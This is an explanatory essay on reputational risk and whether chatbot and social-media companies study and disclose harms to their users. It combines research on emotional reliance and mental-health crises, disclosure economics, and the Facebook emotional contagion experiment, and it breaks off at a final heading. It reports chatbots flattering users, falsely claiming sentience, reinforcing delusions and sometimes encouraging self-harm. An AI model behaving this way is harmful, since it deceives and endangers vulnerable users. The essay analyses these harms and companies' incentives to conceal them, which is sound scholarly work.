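# Reputational risk and whether AI developers study and disclose their products' effects on users

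## What companies can learn about their users, and what they risk by learning it

Companies that run chatbots and social platforms routinely study their users. Most of this internal research, done by staff or commissioned from others, covers questions that guide ordinary product decisions, such as which layout people prefer or why they cancel. Some of it concerns user effects, meaning changes in people's mood, beliefs, relationships, skills or safety caused by using the product. Occasionally it produces an adverse finding, a result suggesting that the product harms some users. Regulators, doctors and parents would want to know about such a finding, but the company may suffer if they learn of it.

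Reputational risk is the loss of trust, customers, staff or political goodwill that a company would suffer if something became known, multiplied by the chance of that loss. A company can therefore lower the risk by making its product less harmful, but also by making an adverse finding less likely to become public, or by never producing one.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September, reports that more than one billion people use the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, each week. At that scale, a problem that occurs in one user in a thousand would affect more than a million people. In the United States, about half of adults use chatbots and a quarter do so almost daily, according to survey figures in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology.

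### The effects at issue

Emotional reliance is dependence on a chatbot for emotional support at the expense of other relationships or of wellbeing. It often develops before people notice it. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them through diaries and later interviews over six months. Most had started with work or school tasks and gradually begun to confide in the chatbot. One noticed the change only after wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Participants also described real help that was cheap and available when therapists were not, so this kind of use is hard to classify as simply good or bad.

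Chatbots can also reinforce delusions by agreeing with a false belief and elaborating on it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

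How a chatbot responds to a suicidal user is plainly a matter of safety. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied contained 69 confirmed messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. According to JCOTS's account of that study, the chatbots discouraged self-harm after only 56.4% of these messages and facilitated or encouraged it after almost 10%. Those percentages are based on few messages, from people who had already been harmed. But *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports a similar, milder problem from other research, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer the person to help.

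Sycophancy, or flattery, is a chatbot's tendency to affirm what users already think. In interviews by Vecchione and colleagues, participants said that chatbots endorsed only their side of a quarrel and that their judgment suffered as a result. JCOTS describes an experiment that assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different groups of chatbot users. Uncritical affirmation made later dealings with people feel more effortful and less satisfying.

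Of the effects discussed here, loss of skills has the least evidence. JCOTS says only that the ability to handle conflict and negotiate boundaries, among other things, may erode as people get used to a companion that never objects.

### What the company has that outsiders lack

A company that runs a chatbot has its users' conversations, along with usage logs that record when each account was active, for how long and whether it came back. It can assign users at random to different versions of the product. It can also survey users and link their answers to months of their behaviour. The link matters because conversations alone are a poor guide to how someone is doing. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that a user who never mentions a psychological state may still be experiencing it.

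Private corporations own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term chatbot data, according to the same paper, and outsiders cannot study it. Outside researchers therefore look for substitutes, such as asking users for their logs. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from a data firm that pays consenting users, with direct identifiers removed. The largest collection of chat logs outside the companies belongs to the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation for people harmed by chatbots. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) put it at almost 450 cases.

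Researchers can use donated logs to study in detail how a conversation goes wrong, but not to estimate how often that happens, because the donors chose themselves. In the Human Line Project's case, they came forward because something had gone wrong. Filtering also reduces the samples substantially. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 donated transcripts from the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI, but only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short conversations and roleplay unconnected with the user's real identity.

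Simulation avoids the need for donors. In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published a test of 77 variants of AI models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for three older ones. This is good evidence that the models' behaviour improved, but it doesn't show how many real users came to harm, because no real users took part and Transluce had designed many of the simulated ones as hard cases.

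Even so, the test depended on the companies' help. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, supplied anonymised information on how real people talk about mental health, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to check whether their consumer apps behave like the programming interfaces that evaluators normally test. The companies had already withdrawn the older models from their apps, so Transluce could not make this comparison for them, and outsiders can no longer test those products as the public used them.

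Outsiders can run experiments, as in the 3,000-person study, but they have to recruit volunteers and often have to build the chatbot too. *When Chatbots Accommodate* also drew on a study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a bot that researchers had set up on an OpenAI model. That is quite different from using a product many times a day for two years. The company may also have changed its product several times by the time a careful outside study appears.

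Outside researchers do not answer to the company, and they can compare rivals, as Transluce did with eight developers. But they are badly placed to establish how common an effect is or whether the product caused it.

### Cause, coincidence and rare events

Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest, and chatbots' claims to be sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. This correlation does not show what causes what. Romance may keep people talking, people who talk for many hours may eventually turn to romance, or loneliness may lead to both. Researchers cannot determine which explanation is right only by observing logs, whether from 19 people or a billion.

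A randomised experiment can help show whether a product causes a change in its users. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group the treatment, and compare the results. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, including their share of lonely people, so a difference larger than chance would produce points to the treatment as the cause. Technology companies constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests, in which some users get version A of a feature, others get version B, and the company compares how they behave. These tests usually measure a commercial outcome, such as whether people return the next day, but adding a survey question about mood takes little extra effort. However, deliberately giving suicidal users worse replies would be unethical, and most tests are too short to detect effects that take years to develop.

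A prevalence estimate is the share of users or conversations that show a given sign in a given period. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Such a figure does not show that the product caused anything, because some people in any large population are suicidal. It also does not show whether the same people are counted each week or new ones are, which only someone who can follow accounts over time could determine.

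Rare signs are also hard to count. Suppose one user in 10,000 has some condition, and an automated detector catches 99% of those cases but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it will flag 99 of the 100 real cases, along with 9,999 people who don't have the condition. The raw count would be about a hundred times too high. A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more people in trouble. OpenAI makes the same point in its post with a medical comparison, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

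### Six decisions

When a company has a concern about its product's effects on users, it makes six decisions before the public hears anything about the concern. Reputational risk can affect each decision.

1. Whether to ask the question. A study that nobody runs cannot leak. Managers who expect an unwelcome answer need not forbid the work; they can find something else for the researchers to do.

2. What to measure. A developer can grade the chatbot's replies, or track what becomes of the people who receive them. Engineers can often improve bad replies before anyone outside sees the figures, so the company can announce the problem and the progress together. A finding that heavy users grow lonelier over a year comes with no such remedy. The results in OpenAI's 2025 post are of the convenient kind: prevalence estimates, and a fall of 65% to 80% in replies that missed its own standards. Replies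 are also far easier to measure than lives, so the choice by itself proves nothing about motive.

3. How to write it up. The share of 0.15% sounds tiny, and the same share of a billion people is 1.5 million. Both descriptions are accurate. An author who imagines the document in a newspaper will pick the gentler one and pile up the caveats, some of which will be correct.

4. Who inside may read it. Every extra reader is another possible source of a leak, like the one that exposed Meta's internal studies of teenagers in 2021. A short list of readers lowers that chance, and it may also leave out the designers who could have fixed the problem.

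5. Whether to publish. If its rivals publish nothing, the company that reports a rate of suicidal conversations is the one that people will associate with them, even if users elsewhere fare no better.

6. Whether to change the product. A change can look like an admission that the old version was harmful. Here, though, bad publicity often works in the users' favour. Mills Rodrigo credits headlines and lawsuits with pressing companies to update their models, and Vecchione and colleagues recall that OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation.

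Fear of a scandal can also favour disclosure. A company with a reputation for safety may lose more if a journalist uncovers a study it hid than if it had published the study itself, so managers who think a leak is likely have reason to publish first.

### Other reasons for silence

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company looked for effects on its users and found none, found some and kept quiet, or never looked. Even when a company has clearly withheld information, fear for its reputation is only one possible reason.

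Legal risk is the prospect of damages, fines or court orders. It often accompanies reputational risk, but either kind of harm can occur without the other. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported an example from Anthropic's share prospectus. The company was in court with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, since customers might delay buying or demand extra protections in their contracts. Conversely, an internal memo of no interest to the press can become damaging evidence in a lawsuit.

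Lost revenue is a separate motive, and it would apply even if a company's findings never leaked. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after its launch. Advertising income tends to grow with use. If a study showed that long sessions were bad for people, the obvious remedy would be shorter sessions, which could reduce that income. Managers who foresee this have a reason not to commission the study.

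People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a company that handed over raw conversations would betray them. But concern for privacy does not explain why a company would withhold every aggregate result it has. Transluce was able to release a privacy-preserving dataset on how real people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

The remaining reason to withhold a result is honest doubt about weak data. The detector may be raising mostly false alarms, the survey scale may never have been validated for chatbot users, or the model in the study may already be out of service. A researcher who withholds a weak result for such reasons is doing the job properly. The doubt is more convincing when the company applies it equally to favorable and unfavorable results. JCOTS quotes two scholars of technology and society, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who observe that corporations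 in several fields have used the difficulty of reaching scientific answers to delay accountability.

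## When it pays a company not to know: the economics of testing and disclosure

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how buyers should interpret a company's silence about its product, and how buyers' reactions affect what sellers choose to find out. They reached an optimistic early conclusion that a seller with evidence should end up revealing all of it, however bad, even if no law requires it.

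### Why silence ought to fail

Suppose five companies sell chatbots. A year's subscription to the safest one is worth $100 to a fully informed customer. The others are worth $80, $60, $40 and $20, because each does more harm than the one before. Each company knows what its product is worth and can prove it. Customers know the range of values but not which company is which.

If all five companies stay silent, customers will pay the average, $60. The companies worth $100 and $80 can charge more by publishing their evidence, so they publish. Customers then know that a silent company is worth $60, $40 or $20, and will pay only the average, $40. The $60 company therefore publishes too. The average of the remaining two is $30, so the $40 company publishes as well. Only the worst company is still silent, and customers can infer that its product is worth $20.

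Firms reveal all they know because buyers treat silence as bad news, a process economists call unraveling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that unraveling applies even to a monopolist, which has no better rivals to expose it. He imagined a seller of boxes that hold anything from zero to 100 apples. A customer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six.

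Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but not falsify them. The salesman will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would, so the buyer's opinion is never too low. But a rational buyer's opinions must be right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either. This means the salesman has hidden nothing that would change the buyer's opinion.

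A law against lying would make a disclosure law unnecessary if markets worked like this, but unraveling depends on strong assumptions. One is that people can easily check the seller's claims. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can verify, with a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy", which no third party can easily check. Claims about a chatbot's effect on loneliness are more like the promise, unless the company lets outsiders examine the study behind them.

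### How bad news hides among no news

Unraveling also requires buyers to know that the seller has evidence. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model could, in effect, verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested relaxing this assumption but did not do so himself. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examined the problem for company managers, who may have private information, such as an earnings forecast, that would move the share price.

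To see Dye's mechanism in the chatbot market, suppose there are now ten companies, two at each of the five values. One company in each pair has studied its product, while the other has not, knows no more than its customers do, and cannot prove its ignorance. The five companies that have not studied their products are silent because they have nothing to report. If the studied companies worth $20 and $40 stay silent too, the average value of the seven silent companies is about $51. The $40 company gains about $11 from silence, and the $20 company gains about $31. The studied company worth $60 would lose by joining them, so it publishes. No company then has a reason to change its decision, so the unraveling stops.

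The companies that have not studied their products have concealed nothing, but each receives about $9 less than the $60 its product is worth on average, because buyers cannot tell them apart from the companies that are concealing results.

Companies find it harder to hide bad results when more of them have studied their products. If nine in ten companies at each value had done so, a silent company could charge only about $34, and the only companies still hiding their results would be those worth $20. Anything that shows outsiders that a study exists therefore makes concealment less attractive, even if it doesn't reveal the result.

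Penalties for concealment can lead sellers to disclose less. In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) considered a seller who has a duty to disclose and must pay damages to the buyer if an investigator later discovers that he withheld something. Over a wide range of conditions, higher damages make this seller disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation if they have been misled will pay more for a silent seller's product, and the higher price tempts more sellers to keep quiet. This happens only if the damages go to the buyers and the expected damages are smaller than the seller's gain from hiding bad news, since larger damages would make hiding it unprofitable.

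Real buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be less sceptical of silence, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. In the five-company market, customers who kept assuming that a silent company's product was of average value would pay $60 for products worth $20 and $40.

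Chatbot users seldom get feedback that might teach them to be more suspicious. Someone who buys bad apples finds out the same day, but a person whose friendships weaken over a year may never connect the change with the chatbot, and can't see how that year would have gone without it.

A user who has never considered that a chatbot might cause harm will not notice that the company says nothing about it. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a monopolist whose customers include some who are unaware that the product could have an adverse effect. The larger that group is, the less likely the company is to disclose, because disclosure would alert people who had no worries. Disclosure becomes more likely if the company can inform customers who are already aware without alerting the rest. Emotional reliance often develops before people notice it,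 so the group unaware of this risk is probably large. Press coverage can shrink that group and so make silence more damaging, even for companies that the coverage does not name.

Companies can also be selective because readers have limited time. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact he was shown, but he never learns how much worse it is.

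### Choosing whether to test

The examples so far do not explain why some companies had evidence and others did not. A company can usually choose whether to gather it. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because knowing it could hurt the company. Skipping a study because it is too expensive for what it would reveal is an ordinary decision, not strategic ignorance.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examines the choice of whether to test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes that work as covering the case in which testing is free. Suppose a company does not know which of the five values its chatbot has. If disclosure is voluntary and everyone knows that testing is free, customers will assume that a silent company has tested and found the worst value. A silent company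 could therefore charge only $20, so the company tests, and unraveling reveals the result.

Now suppose an effective law requires every company to publish any test it runs. Customers then know that a silent company has not tested, so they don't suspect it of hiding a bad result and will pay it the average, $60. Testing would also bring in $60 on average, but with a risk of getting only $20, so a cautious manager chooses not to test. As a result, customers learn less than they would have without the law.

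Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favourable to disclosure duties, at least for sellers. He distinguished information that can raise the value of the thing for sale from mere foreknowledge, which has no value to society. Sellers who are free to stay silent have too strong an incentive to acquire information, because part of what they gain by disclosing it comes at the expense of rivals who stay silent. Requiring sellers to disclose what they know is therefore desirable. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to stay silent. An oil company would have little reason to survey a farmer's land if it had to disclose its findings before making an offer.

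A chatbot company is a seller, so on Shavell's analysis it should have to disclose. But according to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, a mandatory rule gives the best outcome when buyer and seller start out equally informed, while voluntary disclosure can do better under certain conditions if the seller knows more even before investigating. Chatbot companies usually know more at that stage because they see users' complaints and conversations before anyone proposes a formal study.

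Polinsky and Shavell studied in more detail how disclosure rules affect testing. In their model, each company sells a different product and does not know at first how much harm, h, the product causes. A company can pay to find out, at a cost that varies by company. Customers know how likely each level of harm is, but not the actual level or whether the company has learned it. The company is not liable for the harm, and once it learns h, it can prove the value.

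Write π(h) for the company's profit when customers believe that the harm is h. If disclosure is mandatory, learning h is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E[h]),

which is the average profit over all possible results, minus the profit when customers assume average harm. This is positive because a company that knows h can adjust its price to suit. If disclosure is voluntary, learning h is worth more, for two reasons. A company with a bad result can keep quiet and earn as much as one that never tested. And never testing is less profitable than under the mandatory rule, because customers suspect every silent company of hiding something. More companies therefore test when they are free to conceal the result.

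Mandatory disclosure is clearly better than voluntary disclosure for information that companies already hold. Customers learn which products are harmful, and they stop avoiding untested products out of misplaced suspicion. But fewer companies test if they must disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can leave society better off, and gave a numerical example of each.

In both cases, nine in ten customers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The harm is either 4 or 6, and production costs nothing. Testing costs 0.2 for half of the companies and 1 for the other half. Social welfare is what customers gain from the product, minus the harm and the cost of testing.

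If the chance of the lower harm is 0.8, companies with cheap tests run them under either rule. Welfare is 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure, because voluntary disclosure lets some companies hide a harm of 6 from customers who value the product at only 5. If the chance is 0.25, a test is worth 0.175 to the company under mandatory disclosure, which is less than the cheapest test costs, so no company tests. Under voluntary disclosure a test is worth 0.218, so companies with cheap tests run them. Welfare is then 0.15 under mandatory disclosure and about 0.163 under voluntary disclosure.

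Voluntary disclosure has only a small advantage in the last case, and it comes entirely from companies that discover their product does less harm than customers feared, say so, and gain customers who would otherwise have stayed away. In this model, companies cannot use a bad result to make the product safer. In reality, a chatbot developer may quietly fix the problems it finds, so a concealed study can also help users, but only if the developer acts on it. How much a disclosure rule would harm users by discouraging research therefore depends heavily on what companies do with their unpublished findings.

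Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better. They traced the problem to the company's incentive to test, which is usually too weak under mandatory disclosure because customers keep part of the benefit of better information. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the company captures exactly half of that benefit. If regulators could perfectly control which tests companies run, they should also require disclosure, but in practice they know too little to control testing that well. Their example is that US bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

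Liability changes the results in some cases. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took too little care. The companies in the model all take enough care to avoid paying, so the results are the same as with no liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation do not care how risky the product is, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure rules have the same effect. The company still benefits from knowing the risk, because the risk affects the cost of compensation and therefore the right price. If customers can reduce the harm by taking precautions, the company may want to publish bad news so that they do.

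Strict liability has this effect only if injured customers receive full compensation. Someone who has become lonelier after a year of using a chatbot would struggle to prove the cause. Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, described a similar difficulty in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who sue over a toxic product generally have to prove that it caused their illness, which they often cannot do if nobody has researched its effects. A manufacturer can therefore protect itself by not doing the research.

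Companies that do test can still choose a convenient test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) modelled sellers who choose both what to measure and what to disclose. They concluded that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. A customer who sees only a pass cannot tell whether the product barely met the standard or far exceeded it. OpenAI's figures for the share of replies that miss its own standards have a similar limitation, though there are good practical reasons to grade replies this way.

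### A worked example

This example adds leaks and repairs to the choice between studying and not studying. The numbers are invented and in millions of dollars. A company suspects that a feature of its chatbot harms users.

- The chance that the feature is harmful is 0.3.
- A study costs 1 and gives the right answer.
- If the feature is harmful, fixing it is worth 8 to the company. If it is harmless, publishing the reassuring result is worth 2.
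- Publishing an adverse finding costs 20 in lost reputation.
- A concealed adverse finding has a 0.25 chance of leaking, at a loss of 60.
- If the company does no study and the feature is harmful, outsiders have a 0.1 chance of discovering the harm, at a loss of 30.

Concealing here means hiding only an adverse finding. The company still fixes the feature and still publishes a reassuring result. Its expected payoffs are:

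- not studying: −0.3 × 0.1 × 30 = −0.9
- studying and concealing: −1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (8 − 0.25 × 60) = −1.7
- studying and publishing: −1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (8 − 20) = −3.2

The company does not study. The table shows how its choice varies with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Not studying | Studying and concealing | Studying and publishing | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Original numbers | −0.9 | −1.7 | −3.2 | Does not study |
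| Leak chance rises to 0.5 | −0.9 | −6.2 | −3.2 | Does not study |
| Ignorance penalty: outsiders' chance of discovery rises to 0.4 and the loss to 40 | −4.8 | −1.7 | −3.2 | Studies and conceals |
| Higher leak chance and ignorance penalty together | −4.8 | −6.2 | −3.2 | Studies and publishes |
| Loss from publishing falls to 8 | −0.9 | −1.7 | +0.4 | Studies and publishes |

In this example, the risk of leaks discourages the company from running the study. If concealed findings never leaked, the study would be worth 4.7 to the company before its cost, and the company would run it and fix any harm. Once the chance of a leak rises above about 0.2, the company no longer runs the study. At 0.25, the study is worth only 0.2, which is less than it costs. At 0.5, the company would refuse the study even if someone else paid for it, which is a pure case of strategic ignorance. A higher chance of leaks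 makes publishing better than concealing, but it doesn't make either better than not running the study.

A penalty for ignorance has the opposite weakness, since it gives the company a reason to test but not to disclose what it finds. Users in this example still benefit because the company fixes the feature, but doctors and parents learn nothing, and rivals whose products have the same defect get no warning.

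The example also shows when a disclosure law would discourage research. Suppose outsiders have a 0.25 chance of discovering an unstudied harm and the loss is 40, so that not studying has a payoff of −3.0. A company free to conceal its results will study, because studying and concealing has a payoff of −1.7. If the law requires it to publish every result, the payoff from studying falls to −3.2, so the company stops studying and the harm goes unrepaired. With the heavier ignorance penalty in the table, the same law would lead the company to study and publish. A disclosure law therefore works better when companies also face real pressure to investigate.

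If nothing else changes, publishing becomes the best choice once its cost falls below about 12. Part of that cost may be a comparison penalty, the damage a company suffers for reporting a problem that its rivals have but do not measure or report. Mark Zuckerberg made this kind of complaint when he compared Meta with Apple. If every large developer had to publish the same measure, no company would stand out for having the problem, though users who learned that all chatbots had it might use them all less.

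These results depend on the chosen numbers and assumptions. The example treats the chance of a leak as fixed, although a company can reduce it by showing a study to fewer people. It also assumes the company always fixes what it finds. If the fix meant shorter sessions and less advertising income, its value to the company might be 2 instead of 8, or even negative, and studying would look worse in every row.

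### What the models leave out

All of these models treat the company as a single decision-maker with a single aim. In practice, managers decide whether to run a study and researchers carry it out. A researcher may have joined the company to publish, or may lose trust in it when managers ignore an adverse finding. Both make a leak more likely, though the loss of trust depends on how the company responds to the finding. A manager might avoid a study that would benefit the company over ten years because it would bring bad press before the manager's next promotion. A manager who cares about users may also commission research that the company's interests alone would not justify.

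The models also have one main audience, customers, while a chatbot company has many. Parents, regulators, advertisers, investors and potential employees may draw different conclusions from the same result. A report that a thousand users showed signs of mania may reassure a specialist who expected more and alarm a parent who expected none. The company can also tell some audiences and not others, for example by sharing a finding with a regulator in confidence. Many of the people harmed, such as the family of a user with delusions, are not customers, so they can't respond by cancelling a subscription.

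Perhaps the most important omission from Polinsky and Shavell's model is ambiguity. In the model, a test reveals the exact level of harm, but studies of user effects rarely come close to that. A company may find that heavy users are lonelier without knowing whether the product made them so, or that a feature helps most people and harms a few. It cannot prove a level of harm it does not know, so the chain of disclosures that produces unraveling has no proven result to start from. Publishing is also riskier, since critics may treat a correlation as proof. Managers who would never suppress a clear result can sincerely keep asking for one more survey before they publish an unclear one.

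## The emotional contagion experiment: what happened when Facebook published

In June 2014 Facebook, the company now called Meta, published an experiment on its users' emotions in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a prominent American journal. It did so voluntarily, without a leak or a demand from a regulator. By the end of July the lead author had apologised and the journal had printed a statement of concern. Some researchers believe that other companies stopped talking about such work in response.

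### A week in January 2012

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested two opposing ideas about how friends' posts affect people's moods. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory had been Hancock's graduate student. Laboratory studies suggested that moods are contagious, so cheerful friends should make people more cheerful. Other writers suspected that on social networks, seeing friends' good news makes people feel worse by comparison. If the second idea was right, Facebook's product was harming its users, so the company was investigating a question that companies have reason to avoid.

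Facebook's News Feed is the main list of posts a user sees, chosen by an algorithm. From 11 to 18 January 2012, the experiment withheld some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. One group had posts containing a positive word withheld, and another had posts containing a negative word withheld. Each time a user opened the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Users could still find the post on their friend's own page.

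Each experimental group needed its own control group because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and 22.4% contained a negative one. Removing a tenth of the positive posts shortens a feed by 4.68%, while removing a tenth of the negative ones shortens it by 2.24%. Each control group therefore lost the same share of posts as its experimental group, but chosen at random.

Software then counted the emotional words in the participants' own posts from that week, which numbered more than 3 million. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the control group.

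| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive | −0.10 (d = 0.02) | +0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (d = 0.008) | −0.07 (d = 0.02) |

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand. Cohen's d, the figure in brackets, is the difference between the groups divided by the spread among individuals. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.02 means that a random person who saw fewer positive posts would have a lower positive score than a random person from the other group 50.6% of the time, against 50% if the experiment had no effect. Distinguishing effects this small from chance requires a very large sample. The d of 0.001 is probably a misprint, because the test statistic that the paper reports for that comparison implies a d of about 0.01.

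The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote than on the emotion in their posts. People shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, and those shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. A company that depends on user activity would probably care more about this result than about the emotional ones.

### What a count of words can show

The software, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, compares each word with lists of positive and negative terms. This let the experiment run without any researcher reading a post, but it is a crude way to measure meaning. In *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Robinson Meyer (2014) reported that John Grohol, the founder of the website Psych Central, thought the program better suited to novels and essays than to short updates. It counts the "happy" in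 "I am not happy" as a positive word.

Facebook had assigned people at random, so mistakes like this should have been about equally common in all the groups and are more likely to have obscured a real difference than to have created a false one. Some of the "positive" posts that the experiment withheld must also have been complaints, which would have weakened the treatment.

A harder problem is that what people write may not reflect what they feel. Someone whose friends are all reporting bad news may hold back a joke out of tact without feeling any sadder. Kramer and colleagues argued that mere imitation could not explain their results, because people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. Tact could explain that too, since people who see less bad news have less reason to hold back. Kramer and colleagues also pointed out that the software's scores correlate with people's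 ratings of their own wellbeing, but that doesn't establish that a change of one word in a thousand reflects a change in mood.

The method also misses anyone who stopped posting, including any who felt too low to write. The analysis covered only people who posted at least once during the week, about 155,000 in each of the four groups.

The experiment is good evidence that the tone of a feed slightly alters the tone of what people write. It is much weaker evidence about how they felt, and it cannot show whether any individual was harmed. An average effect this small is consistent with a serious effect on a few people, or with no effect on anyone's mood.

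The paper was less cautious, stating that emotional states "can be transferred to others via emotional contagion" and that even an effect size of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013. Academic authors have to persuade a journal that their result matters, while a manager who fears headlines has an incentive to play it down. After the press coverage, Kramer described the impact on users as "the minimal amount to statistically detect it".

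### Consent, and the review that never happened

US rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, normally require researchers to obtain informed consent and let people opt out. The paper relied instead on Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts when opening an account. Robinson Meyer, citing *Forbes*, writes that the version in force in January 2012 did not mention research and that Facebook added the word only that May.

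Under the American Psychological Association's guidelines, psychologists who deceive participants should explain the deception before they finish collecting data and let participants withdraw their data. The paper mentions no such explanation. Users learned of the experiment from the press more than two years after it took place, and even then could not find out whether it had altered their own feeds.

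It was also unclear at first who had approved the study. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper, told *The Atlantic* that she had been concerned until the authors said their local ethics board had approved it. Cornell then said its board had decided no review was necessary, because Hancock had worked only with the results of an experiment that Facebook had already run. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's list of contributions, which credits all three authors with designing the research.

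In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. But he called it a matter of concern that the company's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent. The university had left the experiment to Facebook, which had only its own internal process, so apparently no independent body examined the plan before the experiment affected almost 700,000 people.

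James Grimmelmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued that Facebook had fallen short even of advertising standards, since it at least labels its ads. He described the study as a test of whether Facebook could "make you feel bad without you noticing".

These critics did not object to Facebook studying its effects on people. Facebook could have recruited volunteers and hidden only the details of the design, or told everyone affected when the week ended. It could also have withheld only negative posts, although that would have tested only half of the question. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people who know they are in a study may write differently, so asking for consent would have weakened the evidence somewhat, but the research would still have been possible. OpenAI later ran an experiment on ChatGPT with users who had agreed to take part.

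### The price of publishing

Kramer wrote on Facebook that the researchers had never meant to upset anyone, and that the benefits of the paper "may not have justified all of this anxiety". Without the paper, hardly anyone would have known about the experiment.

*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that in a *Guardian* reader poll taken during the controversy, 84% of respondents had lost trust in Facebook and 66% were considering closing their accounts. People who answer a newspaper's poll during a scandal are not a representative sample of users, and those who consider leaving may not leave. Still, a manager who saw those figures would be unlikely to conclude that publication had been good for the company.

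The backlash was odd because the study's main finding was fairly reassuring. Happy posts did not seem to depress people; if anything, they made what people wrote slightly happier. In economic models of disclosure, a company gains by publishing good news. Facebook published something close to good news, but its reputation suffered because the public judged how the company had obtained the result. Hallinan and colleagues read 2,790 comments on 20 news articles about the study and found that even commenters who defended scientific research paid little attention to this study's possible benefits.

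An earlier Facebook experiment drew little protest, although it involved more than 350 times as many users and Facebook had not asked for their consent either. In 2012 Eytan Bakshy and colleagues at the company published a study of 253 million users in which Facebook had randomly withheld some of the links their friends had shared, to measure how far the feed spreads information.

In October 2014 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced new rules for research. Projects would face closer review before they began if they concerned deeply personal matters, such as emotions, or particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or if they involved working with academics. A panel of Facebook's own staff would review them, and the announcement made no general promise to ask users for consent. The rules addressed a real failing, but they also required extra review for the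 research most likely to be published and for research on whether the product upsets people.

### Did the research go underground?

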